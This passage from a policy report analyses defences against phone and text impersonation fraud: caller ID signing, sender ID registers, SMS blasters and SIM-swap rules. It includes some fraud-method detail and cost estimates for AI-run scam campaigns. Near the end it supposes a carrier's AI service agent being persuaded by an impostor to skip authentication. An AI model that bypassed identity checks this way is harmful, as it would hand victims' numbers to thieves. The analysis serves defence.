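The best international data come from a June 2026 paper by Altwlkany and colleagues. The researchers work for Infobip, a communications company, which let them monitor about 102,000 unused phone numbers outside the US and 12,000 inside it. The monitoring ran from June 2025 to February 2026, with an 11-week break in the summer and a shorter one in November.

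Some of the time, the system rejected every call and stored only the two numbers and the time. At other times it answered, told callers they would be recorded and recorded those who stayed on the line. The researchers discarded any caller's number that appeared only once, to remove misdialled calls. They analysed 8.7 million rejected calls to 65 countries.

US numbers received 95% of these calls, an average of 693 for each US number available at a given time, compared with about four for each number elsewhere. The gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. More than 240,000 different US numbers received calls, so numbers must have rotated through the US pool, and some callers may have been trying to reach the previous owners.

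Almost 90% of calls showed a number from the recipient's own country. The researchers consider this strong evidence that callers fake local numbers so that more people will answer. But the researchers couldn't see where a call began. Domestic telemarketers would produce the same pattern, as would foreign callers who rented local numbers or used SIM boxes.

The paper's rounded figures imply that about 96% of calls to British numbers showed a British number, even though UK providers should already have been blocking calls from abroad with faked landline numbers. Most of these callers were either in the UK or avoiding the block, by using mobile numbers or some other method. The data can't show how many calls the block stopped, because those calls never reached the researchers.

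Nearly a third of calls to Canadian numbers displayed a US number, so being able to check US signatures would be more useful in Canada than in most countries.

Only 119 caller numbers appeared in both the US and the international records, and the researchers infer that almost entirely separate operations target the US and other countries. This is weak evidence, because a single operation that showed people a local number in each country would also produce almost no overlap.

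The recordings show more about how the scams differ. A third of the US calls gave a number to call back, compared with 2% of the international calls. A caller who fakes a number has to give a real one to get a call back, so investigators have a number to trace even when the call has no signature. A language model used to sort the calls by subject classed 60% of the international ones as financial services, twice the US share.

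### Where there is neither signing nor border blocking

Much of Africa and South America seems to have neither defence. For Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana and South Africa, Altwlkany and colleagues describe laws and rules that make phone companies verify their users' identities, filter spam calls or keep opt-out lists. Argentina requires operators to detect and block spam calls. Since August 13, 2025, Chile has required businesses to prefix commercial calls with 600 if the customer already has a relationship with the company and 809 if the call is unsolicited. The prefixes help people recognise honest telemarketers, but a fraudster has no reason to use 809.

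The survey's record of national rules is incomplete. Its only entry for Saudi Arabia is a warning to consumers, although Ofcom lists the country among those with live roaming checks. Other countries may also have defences that are missing from the survey.

### Foreign callers with American providers

In a May 2026 proposal, the FCC asks what more the US should do about calls from abroad. The proposal would strengthen the know-your-upstream-provider rules, which require a provider to vet the companies that send it calls. The FCC believes this would force gateway providers to examine foreign providers and stop accepting calls from those that send illegal ones. It also hopes to expose foreign companies that set up a token US business so that their calls look domestic.

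The Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspect calls in the US, told the FCC that some companies claiming to be American appear to be overseas. The American Bankers Association and other trade groups said that most illegal calls originate inside the US. Their consultant said that illegal callers set up a US phone company to place the first call, and that once the victim answers, a second call over the internet connects the victim to a scammer abroad. If that is typical, the call that rings the victim's phone usually doesn't pass through a gateway provider, the US company that receives calls from foreign networks.

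The FCC asks whether gateways should have to write vetting requirements into their contracts with foreign providers. It also asks whether gateways currently pass on foreign signatures unchanged, and whether to forbid this until cross-border recognition exists.

The FCC is wary of recognition itself. It asks whether the standard has enough safeguards to stop fraudsters abroad from getting their calls authenticated as legal, and whether US authorities would have jurisdiction over foreign companies that misuse it. It also asks whether STI-GA should deny foreign providers the tokens they need to sign US calls. Denying them would reverse STI-GA's decision that the signer's location doesn't matter.

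Somos, a company that manages phone numbers, suggested a compromise in which the FCC would prohibit calls from abroad that show a US number without proof of a right to use it. If an authorised US provider took responsibility for the caller's information, the caller's location wouldn't count against the call. This would protect a bank's overseas call centre, but also an impostor who had persuaded a US provider to vouch for a rented number.

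In October 2025 the FCC asked about the simpler idea of using a particular origin identifier in the token to mark calls that started abroad. The response was mixed, and the wireless trade association CTIA argued against making the identifier mandatory.

### An AI campaign run from abroad

Suppose the impostor with 10,000 tailored calls to make is calling from outside the target country. The table shows how each defence would treat the numbers they might use.

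| Number shown | Border controls | US-style signing |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's landline number, faked | Gateway blocks the call | Gateway signs it with a C and delivers it |
| Domestic mobile number, faked | A live check usually catches it; the UK will withhold the number from July 2027 | Gateway signs it with a C and delivers it |
| Number rented from a domestic provider | No effect if the call starts in the country | Provider can correctly give an A |
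| Number on a domestic SIM card | No effect | Carrier can correctly give an A |
| Genuine foreign number | No effect | Gateway has no duty to sign |

Border blocking is clearly better against a faked bank number, because the customer's phone never rings. With signing alone, the call gets through unless the terminating provider's software blocks it based on the C attestation and other evidence. Blocking also doesn't require foreign providers to cooperate.

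Withholding a mobile number is a weaker defence. In an Ofcom survey in February 2026, 24% of UK phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar UK mobile number, 17% a withheld number and 8% a number with an unfamiliar foreign country code. If people behave as they say, an impostor whose number is withheld would need to make about 40% more calls to get as many answers. This would raise costs for a call centre that pays people to dial, but add little to the cost of using AI agents, since unanswered calls are generally free. The greater benefit may be that people who do answer are more suspicious.

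Neither defence can stop a campaign that uses rented numbers, and AI makes such a campaign easier to run from abroad. The scheme the bankers' consultant described needs a second connection because the person talking is overseas. An AI calling agent is software, so an impostor abroad can run it on a rented server in the victim's country and connect it to a local phone provider, and the call never crosses a border.

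When callers rent real numbers, signing is more useful than border blocking, though mainly after the calls have been made, because investigators can still use the signature to find the provider that put the calls on the network. A country that blocks faked numbers at its border comes to depend more on how carefully its own providers check the people who rent real ones.

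## Do sender ID rules stop impersonation by text message?

An impostor who texts under a bank's name doesn't have to show a phone number, so call signing and border blocking don't stop the text. Several countries now keep registers of permitted sender IDs to prevent this. The registers seem to work against faked names, but they check only names. Most texts carry a number instead, and fraudsters can also reach a phone without using SMS, or without using a real phone network.

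### Why a false text joins a real conversation

The company that submits a text fills in the sender field with a phone number or a name of up to 11 characters. The recipient's phone groups texts by this field alone, so a fraudster's text sent as "CBA" appears in the same thread as the bank's real texts.

Businesses usually send texts through an aggregator, a company that collects messages from many customers and passes them to carriers. A text may go through several aggregators, and the recipient's carrier may know only the last one.

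STIR/SHAKEN doesn't cover text messages. It puts a signed token in the message that sets up an internet call, but much SMS traffic still moves over older signalling or aggregators' own connections, which have no agreed place for a token. SHAKEN also certifies a customer's right to use a phone number, so it can't certify a sender name like "CBA" that has no number attached. The IETF published an extension for signing text messages in 2023, but carriers have not deployed it for ordinary SMS.

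### How a name gets onto a register

In Australia, a bank that wants to show a name as the sender of its texts asks the telco that sends them. The telco must first establish a "valid use case", meaning that the name matches the bank's business name, company name, trade mark or domain name, according to JD Supra's *Australia*. The telco then applies to the regulator, ACMA. An organisation without an Australian Business Number has to use a specially certified telco, which must also verify the organisation's identity, according to ACMA (2025).

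Before switching on the bank's account, the telco must also confirm that the name is on the register, that the bank authorised the person making the request, and that the register allows this telco to send under the name, according to ACMA's *Key compliance and readiness checklist* (2026). If a text arrives with an unregistered name, the sending or delivering telco replaces the name with "Unverified". The phone then groups all "Unverified" texts in one thread, separate from the bank's real messages. Telcos must block texts from Australian messaging companies that haven't joined the scheme.

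Sender ID rules rely on checking a name against a list. This check doesn't give the recipient's carrier proof of who wrote a particular text, as a digital signature would. An impostor who broke into a bank's account with its messaging company could send texts under the bank's registered name, and they would appear in the same thread as the bank's real texts.

To register a sender ID in Singapore, a sender needs a local company number. A foreign business can get one by registering a branch or subsidiary there, according to the *Factsheet on Full SMS Sender ID Registry Regime* from IMDA, the country's telecoms regulator. The registry assigns names first come, first served, and may ask for a trade mark or other evidence of a sender's claim to a name. Senders must also use licensed aggregators. An impostor could set up a company with a plausible name, but doing so would leave records.

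In Ireland, an organisation can register its own name as a sender ID and must say which aggregators will carry its texts. Commsrisk's *How a Sailing Club Hacked Ireland's SMS Sender ID Registry* describes a Dublin sailing club's registration. The writer, Marie Casey, is a member of the club and works for a company that sells fraud detection. Nobody at the club knew which aggregator it used, and its software supplier didn't reply to questions, so Casey selected all 95 on the list. ComReg, the Irish regulator, approved the name temporarily and told the club to pick the right aggregator. In the meantime, a fraudster could have used the club's name through any of the 95.

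### Why three countries label instead of blocking

| | Singapore | Ireland | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling began | January 31, 2023 | July 3, 2025 | July 1, 2026 |
| Label on unregistered names | "Likely-SCAM" | "Likely Scam" | "Unverified" |
| Blocking of unregistered names | Not in force | Due October 3, 2025, then deferred | Not in force |
| Names registered | More than 2,600 (January 2023) | 21,569 (August 2026) | More than 17,000 (June 2026) |

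The Singapore count comes from Commsrisk and the Australian one from ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026). Singapore's regulator planned to label unregistered names for about six months, as a transition, but SGNIC, which runs the registry, still describes them as labelled.

ComReg says Ireland postponed blocking because some aggregators had technical problems. Its registry page also acknowledges that carriers were labelling some registered names "Likely Scam". Australia has set no final date for registration. ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) describes labelling as a way to give businesses time while the register grows. Telcos that break the rules face court-ordered penalties of up to A$250,000 per contravention.

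India's sender ID rules have blocked genuine texts, which is what the regulators are worried about. The rules require a business to register itself, its sender names and a template for each kind of message, with gaps for details such as an amount or a date. Operators compare every commercial text with the templates and reject any that don't match. When operators began these checks in March 2021, they blocked so many genuine texts, including login codes from banks, that the regulator suspended the checks for a week.

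Wrongly labelling a text as a scam does less harm than wrongly blocking it, but each mistake makes the label less useful. ComReg's *Combatting Scam SMS* (2026) reports that the share of texts with a sender name that were labelled "Likely Scam" had settled at 3% to 4% by August 2025. Businesses sent an estimated 615 million texts in Ireland in 2024. At that volume, carriers would label roughly 1.5 to 2 million texts a month, an unknown number of them from honest organisations that never registered their sender IDs.

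Casey goes further and argues that a text marked "Likely Scam" is now almost certain to be legitimate, because fraudsters have given up on sender names. Her evidence, mostly messages that acquaintances showed her, is too weak to support that claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If a register deters fraudsters faster than businesses join it, a growing share of the labelled texts will come from legitimate senders such as sailing clubs. Casey's own club has moved its announcements to WhatsApp.

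The Mobile Ecosystem Forum, an industry body, developed the first such register in the UK, and Singapore used it as a model. Membership of the UK register is voluntary, so a carrier can protect the names that banks have listed but can't treat every unlisted name as suspect. Ofcom's October 2025 proposals included a limit on how many texts a subscriber can send, aimed at fraud from ordinary numbers.

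### What happened to text fraud

The most direct evidence that the registers work comes from Ireland. According to ComReg, a large retail bank there had no reports of texts faking its sender IDs between the registry's launch and March 2026. This is the right measure, since the registry is meant to prevent faked names, but it would be more convincing with a figure for the year before the launch and results from other banks.

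Text fraud as a whole continued. Another bank, AIB, found that SMS accounted for nearly 60% of reported frauds in the first ten months of 2025. Six of those months came before labelling, so the figure can't show whether the registry helped. The carrier Three Ireland blocked close to half a million fraudulent texts in 2025 and 650,000 in the first five months of 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Up to 26 million scam calls intercepted by just one operator* (2026). The monthly rate roughly tripled, but it is unclear from these counts whether fraudsters sent more texts or Three got better at catching them.

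Singapore has the longest record. The regulator credited labelling with helping to cut SMS scam cases by 70% within three months, according to ZDNET's *Singapore struggles with scams as cybercrime cases keep climbing*. Carriers had been blocking reported scam texts and links since 2019, so that blocking is unlikely to have caused a sudden drop in 2023. Some of the fraud may have moved to messaging platforms. The Singapore Police Force reported that cases beginning on those platforms rose from 12,368 in 2023 to 15,145 in 2024, when only 1,285 began by SMS.

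SMS cases then fell by another 65% between 2024 and 2025, according to MDDI (2026), Singapore's digital ministry. That would leave about 450 for the year. The register can't easily explain this second fall, because labelling was in force throughout both years. Several other things changed:

- In April 2024, Singapore limited each person to ten postpaid SIM cards per carrier.
- In July 2024, all government agencies began texting under the single name "gov.sg". MDDI (2026) reports no scam texts from that name since.
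- Authorities cut off more than 105,000 scam-related mobile lines in 2025.
- Scams of all kinds became less common. Cases fell by 26% between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026).

Measures against SIM cards should also reduce scam calls, but cases that began with a call fell by only 19%. Something specific to texts, plausibly the "gov.sg" sender ID, therefore probably contributed to the larger fall in cases that began with a text. Heavier penalties, including caning for people who supply SIM cards to scammers, took effect on December 30, 2025, too late to have made much difference.

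Anyone evaluating Australia's register will face a similar problem. ACMA (2026) reports that complaints to the regulator about scam texts fell from 334 in the year to June 2024 to 87 the following year, before the register became compulsory. They then levelled off, with 64 in the next nine months. Telcos were already blocking scam texts under earlier rules, and stopped 45.2 million in the first three months of 2026. A voluntary pilot register also protected some of the names that scammers used most often. Reported losses to SMS scams, which were nearly A$18 million in 2025, are probably a better baseline than such a small number of complaints.

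### The American system registers campaigns

US carriers don't support sender names, so an impostor has to put the bank's name in the text itself. Businesses send from ordinary ten-digit numbers, and the industry requires them to register through a company called The Campaign Registry. A business gives its legal name and tax number, describes the purpose of its texts, supplies samples and explains how recipients agreed to receive them. Carriers use this information to decide how many texts the campaign may send, and they block unregistered texts or charge extra for them. They also charge for violations. In 2024 T-Mobile set a $2,000 charge for phishing, which messaging companies can pass on to the customer responsible.

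This is a stronger check on the sender than a list of names, since it covers what the business intends to say. But the recipient sees only a number, with no sign that anyone has vetted it. The scheme also applies only to business messaging, so a fraudster using consumer SIM cards doesn't register.

The FCC's rules are narrower. Under its 2023 orders, carriers must block texts from numbers that are invalid, unallocated or unused, and from numbers whose owners have said they never send texts. They must also block a number after the FCC notifies them of illegal texts from it. A text from a working number gets through until someone complains and the agency acts.

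The FCC asked in 2022 and twice more in 2023 whether to require authentication for texts. It had adopted no requirement by mid-2025, and the attestation proposal it published in May 2026 concerns calls. The US therefore has neither a register of sender names nor signed texts.

### Ordinary numbers

None of the three registers covers texts from ordinary mobile numbers. These are most of the texts sent in Ireland, where business texts made up about 27% of the 2.3 billion sent in 2024. ComReg reproduces a scam text written as if from An Post, the postal service, that shows a mobile number as the sender. In the "Hi Mam" scam, the impostor pretends to be the victim's child with a new phone, so a business name as the sender would make the text less believable.

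ComReg predicted that the registry would push fraudsters towards these numbers, and Casey found that this had happened in the messages she collected. The registry also pushed some legitimate senders towards them. Casey noticed that blood donation clinics were sending reminders from what looked like ordinary numbers, which may be the safest way to keep an important text from being labelled a scam.

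SIM farms make this route cheap. Irish carriers blocked about 9,500 scammers' SIM cards in the first half of 2023, but those cards had already sent 38 to 46 million texts, an average of 4,000 to 4,800 each. The carriers blocked cards by hand, which gave fraudsters plenty of time to recover the price of a SIM.

A filter that reads messages could catch some of these texts earlier. ComReg lists the UK, the US, Australia and Singapore among the countries that have one. Ireland has none, because scanning content needs legislation. In April 2025 the responsible minister decided that scanning everyone's texts by default would be a disproportionate intrusion on privacy. The government has since considered an opt-in version.

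In March 2026, ComReg proposed measures that don't involve reading texts. Carriers would score messages by metadata such as the sending number, route and timing, and automatically block SIM cards that behaved like a scammer's. They would also cap the number of texts from each subscription. The proposal gives 200 a day as an example. At that rate, a card would need at least three weeks to send as many texts as the Irish cards did. ComReg also proposed stopping phones from opening known scam websites by intercepting the lookup that turns a web address into a network location. This could help with links from any messaging app, if the phone uses the carrier's lookup service.

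A daily cap on texts per SIM card works best alongside a limit on how many cards each person can hold. At 200 texts per card, an impostor would need 50 cards to send 10,000 texts in a day. Singapore allows each person ten postpaid cards and three prepaid ones, so four people willing to register cards for the impostor could supply enough. Finding those people is an obstacle for a small-time fraudster but a minor task for a criminal group.

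### Messages that only look like texts

Apple's iMessage and Google's version of RCS, a newer messaging standard, send messages over the internet, and the sender ID register doesn't cover them. Fintech News Singapore points out that both appear in the same app as SMS. A customer who has learned to trust the names on texts may not notice that a message wasn't sent by SMS.

In November 2025, Singapore's police ordered Apple and Google to block or filter accounts imitating "gov.sg" and to either hide the profile names of unknown senders or make them less prominent. The companies had a week to comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Police Force issued implementation directives requiring Apple and Google prevent spoofing*. *Issuance of Implementation Directives to Apple and Google* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, describes the aim as preventing the spoofing of government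 agencies.

Fraudsters also impersonated private companies. Between June 24 and August 5, 2026, at least 251 people reported iMessages from fraudsters who posed as couriers and asked for a small redelivery fee, with losses of more than S$1.2 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Phishing Scams Impersonating Courier Companies Via Apple Imessage* (2026). That is about six cases a day from a single type of scam. All scams that began by SMS, the channel that the register protects, averaged little more than one case a day in 2025, so the rate for the iMessage scam was nearly five times as high.

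Apple disables links from unknown senders until the recipient interacts with the sender. The courier messages asked people to reply "Y" or "1", and replying activated the link. Many came from random email addresses or foreign numbers, which gave recipients reason to be suspicious. A filter that moved messages from unknown senders to a separate folder would have helped, and the police advise people to turn it on.

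A register of sender names cannot detect scams sent from a hijacked WhatsApp account, because the account and the name on it are genuine. In the first half of 2026, Singapore recorded 391 cases in which scammers took over someone's WhatsApp account and asked that person's contacts for money. Singapore's government has proposed penalties of up to S$10 million for online services that break its anti-scam codes, far more than an Australian telco risks for mislabelling a text.

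### Fake base stations

A fake base station, or "SMS blaster", is a radio transmitter that imitates a carrier's mast. Phones connect to strong signals, and on 2G, the oldest digital mobile standard still in use, they can't check that a mast belongs to a real carrier. The device draws nearby phones onto a 2G connection and sends them texts under any name its user chooses. These texts never enter a carrier's network, so sender ID registers, content filters and caps can't block them.

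In November 2024, Thai police in Bangkok arrested the driver of a van whose equipment had sent close to a million texts in three days. In June 2025, a London court sentenced a student to more than a year in prison for driving an SMS blaster around the city in the back of a car. The blaster's texts imitated organisations including the British government.

A blaster reaches phones within a few kilometres at most, and someone has to stay near it, so police can catch the operator. This makes it poorly suited to a campaign run by software from abroad. But people within range lose the protection of a register, because a false "CBA" text can again appear among the real ones.

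The best defence is to turn off 2G on the phone. Many Android phones have a setting that does this except for emergency calls, and Apple's Lockdown Mode also disables 2G. A carrier can't protect phones by closing its own 2G network, because the blaster transmits its own 2G signal. Carriers can look for clusters of phones that suddenly drop off the network in one place, which may help police find the vehicle.

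### What happens when every text is different

Filters that look for repeated wording become less useful when AI writes each text afresh. How much this matters depends on what the text asks for. A false delivery notice needs a link or a phone number, which a filter can look for however the rest is worded. The impostor can change the link too, but has to keep setting up new web addresses. A message like "Hi Mam, I've lost my phone" needs no link, so if AI varies the wording, a filter has very little in the first text to distinguish it from a real one.

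Few studies have measured how well filters catch AI-written scam texts. ComReg warns that AI will make scam texts more believable and let fraudsters hold conversations at scale, but one of the cases it cites is a cloned voice of Italy's defence minister, which isn't evidence about text filters. In the closest test, by Gressel and colleagues, three content filters flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations. Those filters screen the output of AI models, whereas a carrier's filter can also use the sender's history.

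Varied wording would not affect ComReg's metadata filter, which does not examine the text. The filter would force the impostor to spread messages over more SIM cards. If a card costs €5, sending 10,000 texts at the Irish rate of at least 4,000 per card takes three cards and €15. If automatic blocking stopped each card after 50 texts, the impostor would need 200 cards and €1,000, several times the $150 that the AI-written conversations would cost at Squire's measured price.

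Whether sender ID rules are enough to stop impersonation depends on how many people respond to the texts. ComReg reasons that a scam that breaks even with one victim per 10,000 texts may become unprofitable if defences cut its success rate to one in 100,000. If tailoring made each text ten times as persuasive, the rate would return to one in 10,000.

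## Can carriers keep a phone number out of an impostor's hands?

SIM swaps and port-out fraud both give an impostor control of a victim's number, and the victim's phone loses service. In a port-out, the impostor asks a second carrier to take over the number, and the victim's carrier releases it.

US complaints about SIM swaps have halved since 2022, while recorded cases in the UK have multiplied. Carriers control whether a number moves, but much of the damage depends on banks and websites treating possession of the number as proof of identity.

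### What a stolen number is worth

STIR/SHAKEN can't detect a stolen number. After a SIM swap, the carrier's records link the impostor's SIM to the victim's account, so the carrier gives the impostor's calls an A attestation. After a port-out, the new carrier does the same. When the impostor calls the victim's relatives, they see the name they saved in their contacts, and if they call the number back, they reach the impostor.

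The incoming texts are usually worth more to a thief, because many banks and websites text a one-time code to confirm a login. A thief who has found the victim's password in a data leak then needs only the code. Princeton University researchers examined more than 140 websites that offered phone-based authentication and found 17 where a SIM swap was enough to take over an account even without the password, according to *Security policy audits* (2022).

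Someone can also get another person's number without deceiving a carrier, because carriers reissue numbers that customers give up. The Princeton researchers looked at 259 numbers available to new customers and found that 100 were linked to leaked login details. A new subscriber with one of those numbers might have received the previous owner's codes.

### How impostors get past the carrier

The best-known test of carriers' identity checks is a 2020 study by Lee, Kaiser and colleagues at Princeton, who called five US prepaid carriers and tried to swap the SIMs on their own accounts, ten times at each. Every carrier used at least one check that an attacker could easily defeat. One carrier accepted details of recent incoming calls as proof of identity. An impostor could pass that check by calling the victim first, then giving the carrier the time of that call and the number it came from.

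Other attempts succeeded because representatives forgot to authenticate the caller, gave hints or revealed the customer's personal information, or went ahead after the caller had failed the checks. The fifty calls, all about prepaid accounts, show that these weaknesses existed, but they are not enough to estimate a failure rate for the industry. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had stopped using call logs to identify customers.

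Independent tests on this scale have been rare since then. In *Mobile networks must step up to prevent Sim-swap fraud*, an article for the consumer organisation Which?, Cavaglieri warns that UK networks' weak security checks still help fraudsters.

Better questions don't help if the employee is working with the thief. The cryptocurrency investor Michael Terpin sued AT&T over about $24 million stolen in 2018, alleging that hackers had bribed a worker at an AT&T retailer to swap Terpin's SIM. If the carrier lets customers change SIMs online, an impostor may need only a stolen password for the customer's account.

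A phone with an electronic SIM downloads a profile containing the subscriber's identity and keys, often after the customer scans an activation code. *Security Analysis of the Consumer Remote SIM Provisioning Protocol* (2022) describes how an impostor can get this profile by posing as the customer when ordering it or by obtaining an activation code meant for the customer. Either method can give the impostor the customer's number even if the download is cryptographically sound. The paper calls the attack "fairly realistic" and notes that the strength of the identity check depends on the carrier and on national regulations.

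### Complaints fell in the US and rose in the UK

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 971 complaints about SIM swaps in 2025, roughly one in every 1,000 of its complaints. Losses totaled $17.4 million, or about $17,900 per SIM-swap complaint. SIM-swap complaints have fallen by 52% and losses by 76% since 2022, when the center counted 2,026 complaints and $72.7 million in losses.

Under-reporting affects these figures too, and some victims may report an emptied bank account without realising that someone had stolen their number first.

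T-Mobile reports a much larger improvement, with successful SIM swaps against its customers down more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). In a rough comparison with the FBI's figures, T-Mobile must have accounted for just over half of all US swaps in 2022 if complaints track actual swaps and the number at other carriers didn't change. If its share was smaller, other carriers improved too.

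EconoTimes' *T-Mobile Reports More Than 99% Fewer Successful Customer SIM-Swap Attacks* (2026) says the company credits the drop to identity checks, two account locks and other measures. T-Mobile also reports a 99% fall in employee logins stolen through phishing. That could be as important as the locks, because a thief with an employee's login may be able to make the swap directly.

The British figures come from Cifas, a fraud prevention service whose members file cases to a shared database. Members filed nearly 3,000 unauthorised SIM swaps in 2024, according to Cifas' *1,055% surge in unauthorised SIM swaps* (2025). A further 38% rise in 2025 would bring that year's total to about 4,000, or 1% of the 444,000 fraud cases counted in Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026). In the first half of 2026, SIM swaps were up 402% on the same period of 2025, according to Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%)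 fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*.

SIM swaps probably did rise, but I wouldn't rely on the 402% figure. If the 2025 cases were spread evenly over the year, a 402% rise means about 10,000 swaps in six months, 8,000 more than a year earlier. But account takeovers of all kinds, which seem to include SIM swaps, rose by only 5%, to nearly 40,000. Other takeovers would therefore have had to fall by about 6,000, even though those of online retail and card accounts rose sharply. Early 2025 may have had unusually few swaps, or members may have changed how they classify cases.

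### How a fake ID moved the price of bitcoin

On January 9, 2024, the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced that the agency had approved the first exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. The SEC had not yet approved them. According to US prosecutors, the post resulted from a SIM swap.

Eric Council Jr. received the personal details of someone whose phone number was linked to the SEC's account. He printed a fake identity card, took it to an AT&T store in Huntsville, Alabama, and got a SIM for that person's number. He then bought an iPhone, put the SIM in it and passed the codes it received to accomplices, who took over the account and falsely posted that the SEC had approved bitcoin funds. Bitcoin rose by more than $1,000 after the post and fell by more than $2,000 once the SEC corrected it. The SEC approved the funds the next day. In May 2025 a court sentenced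 Council to 14 months in prison.

The carrier was only one of the weak points. SEC staff had asked X to turn off two-factor authentication in July 2023 because they were having trouble logging in, and it stayed off until after the takeover. Anyone who controlled the phone number could therefore reset the password, as on the 17 websites in the Princeton research. Council didn't need a cloned voice or any other AI tool, because an employee accepted a card he had printed.

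### What the FCC ordered

The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud* (2023) requires mobile carriers to authenticate customers securely before any SIM change or port-out, on both prepaid and contract lines. Carriers choose their own methods and must review them at least once a year, but they cannot accept readily available biographical details, account information, recent payments or call records as proof of identity. An impostor could pass a check based on call records by calling the victim first.

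A carrier may still text a code to the number before moving it. The code reaches the real customer as long as they still have the SIM, but an impostor can call them and talk them into reading it out. The FCC encourages carriers to combine text codes with another method. Council got past an in-person check of a government identity card, which is normally among the stronger methods, so none of these methods would necessarily have stopped him.

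The order adds several defences in case authentication fails:

- **Notices.** The carrier must tell the customer about a request before carrying it out, because a text sent afterwards would go to the thief. AT&T argued that customers would tire of these notices, and the FCC replied that people rarely change SIMs. The larger problem is time. A carrier can make the change as soon as it has sent the notice, and a customer who is asleep won't see it.
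- **Locks.** Every customer can have a free lock that blocks SIM changes and port-outs until the customer removes it. Banking groups wanted locks on by default, but the FCC refused, partly because prepaid customers might struggle to prove who they are when they want to unlock. The lock therefore protects only people who know to turn it on. An impostor who gets into the account may be able to turn it off, and the FCC set no waiting period after that.
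- **Limits on staff.** Representatives who take calls must not be able to see customer records until the caller has passed authentication, so they can't give hints. This does little about a bribed employee who falsely records a pass. The FCC considered requiring two employees to approve each change but decided that this would burden too many honest requests.

Carriers must also record the number of SIM change requests, the number of successful frauds and the average time taken to fix them, and keep the figures for three years. They have to give the figures to the FCC only if it asks. The FCC could use such records to check a claim like T-Mobile's, but the public couldn't.

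The FCC delayed the 2023 order's requirements for carriers. Most were due to take effect on July 8, 2024, and the rest once the White House budget office had reviewed the paperwork involved. Trade associations asked for more time, suggesting March 2025 or the end of the review, according to American Legal Blogger's *FCC grants partial waiver of SIM swap port out fraud compliance deadlines* (2024). The FCC rejected the March date but postponed all the obligations until the review was complete, as Commsrisk's *Delay of New US Rules to Prevent SIM Swap and Port-Out Frauds* explains. It is unclear whether the review has finished. Carriers also have an older duty to take reasonable measures against unauthorised access to customer records, which, according to the 2023 order, includes keeping up with SIM-swap techniques.

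### Whether to make everyone wait

The FCC also considered a 24-hour delay before each SIM change. The wireless trade association CTIA objected that someone with a lost or broken phone would spend a day unable to call friends or emergency services. The FCC agreed and did not require the delay, but it allowed carriers to impose one when they suspect fraud.

Indian carriers activate a replacement SIM but block texts to and from it for 24 hours, which keeps a thief from receiving texted codes while still letting the customer make calls. Since July 2024, India has also barred customers from moving a number to another carrier within seven days of a SIM replacement. The text block also stops honest customers from receiving their bank's texts for a day, and a thief could still receive a code that a bank reads out in an automated call.

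Since 2022, Australia has required carriers to use multi-factor authentication before completing high-risk requests, including SIM swaps. This rule is more specific than the FCC's general standard, but it doesn't give the customer extra time if an impostor passes the check.

### What a bank can ask the carrier

A bank can impose its own delay after a SIM change. Before texting a code or approving a large payment, it can ask the carrier whether the SIM for the customer's number has changed recently. CAMARA, an open-source project that works with the mobile industry association GSMA, publishes a common format for this lookup. The bank sends the number and a period in hours, and the carrier returns yes or no. Another version returns the date of the last change. If the SIM changed yesterday, the bank can hold the payment or ask for a different proof of identity.

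Banks in Mozambique began checking for recent SIM swaps and blocking transactions for a few days after one. The security company Kaspersky reported in 2019 that SIM-swap fraud against these banks had fallen sharply, which is some evidence that the approach works.

The lookup can't distinguish a thief from a customer with a new phone, so the bank needs another way to help the honest customer. It also works only if the carrier takes part and the bank checks at the right moment, since a check in the morning will miss a swap at noon. X, or any other website that texts login codes, would have to make the same check to protect its users.

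### When the carrier pays

Keverenge reports that T-Mobile paid $33 million after a SIM swap cost one customer $38 million in cryptocurrency. A private arbitrator made the award, which the customer's lawyers announced in March 2025. The award is nearly twice the total SIM-swap losses that Americans reported to the FBI that year, which suggests how much a few wealthy victims can affect the annual figures.

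An arbitration award doesn't set a precedent that other victims can rely on. Terpin's case against AT&T went through the courts, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court revived one of his claims, under the law that requires carriers to protect customer information. AT&T had argued that the swap didn't expose any information covered by that law. The ruling gave other victims a legal argument to use against their carriers, though it didn't decide whether AT&T was liable.

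Liability gives carriers a reason to spend money on checks that mostly protect other companies' accounts. But for a victim who lost $17,900, the FBI's average, a lawyer and an expert witness may cost more than the claim is worth.

### What AI adds

Cifas attributes the 2025 rise in British SIM swaps to stolen personal data and "increasingly automated attack methods", according to Professional Security. Cifas sees many cases, but its assessment doesn't include how many swaps involved AI, and automation can mean something as simple as software that tries stolen passwords.

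A cloned voice probably does little to help an impostor deceive a carrier's help desk, because the representative has never heard the customer speak. Cloning matters more if the carrier uses software that recognises customers by voice.

Repeated attempts may be the greater danger. The FCC cites the Princeton finding that some carriers let a caller through after one correct answer, even if the caller had failed many earlier checks. If one representative in 20 skips the check, an impostor who calls 50 times has a 92% chance of reaching at least one who does. If each call lasts ten minutes, an AI calling agent could make all 50 for about $30 at the voice and line prices assumed earlier. This is a calculation rather than an observed attack, and it assumes the carrier doesn't notice the repeated attempts.

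The FCC order requires carriers to have procedures for failed authentication attempts, but it doesn't require them to tell customers about those attempts. Carriers had said that they often don't know why someone is calling until that person has passed authentication. In a companion notice, the FCC (2023) asked how carriers should notify customers of failed attempts. AI callers strengthen the case for such notices, since learning of 49 failed attempts would give a customer a useful warning.

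An impostor might also target a carrier's own AI service agent. If the agent can change SIMs, the impostor might persuade it to skip a step, as some callers persuaded human representatives in the Princeton study. This is conjecture based on how language models behave, not on a documented swap. The carrier can prevent it by having separate software refuse every SIM change until the customer has passed authentication, whatever the AI agent concludes. An AI agent with that restriction could be safer than a person, because it can't take a bribe or override the system for a caller who sounds upset.

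The FCC's limit on access to records refers to "employees", so it is unclear whether the limit covers software. But carriers must authenticate the customer for every SIM change, whether a person or software handles the request.

### The retreat from text-message codes

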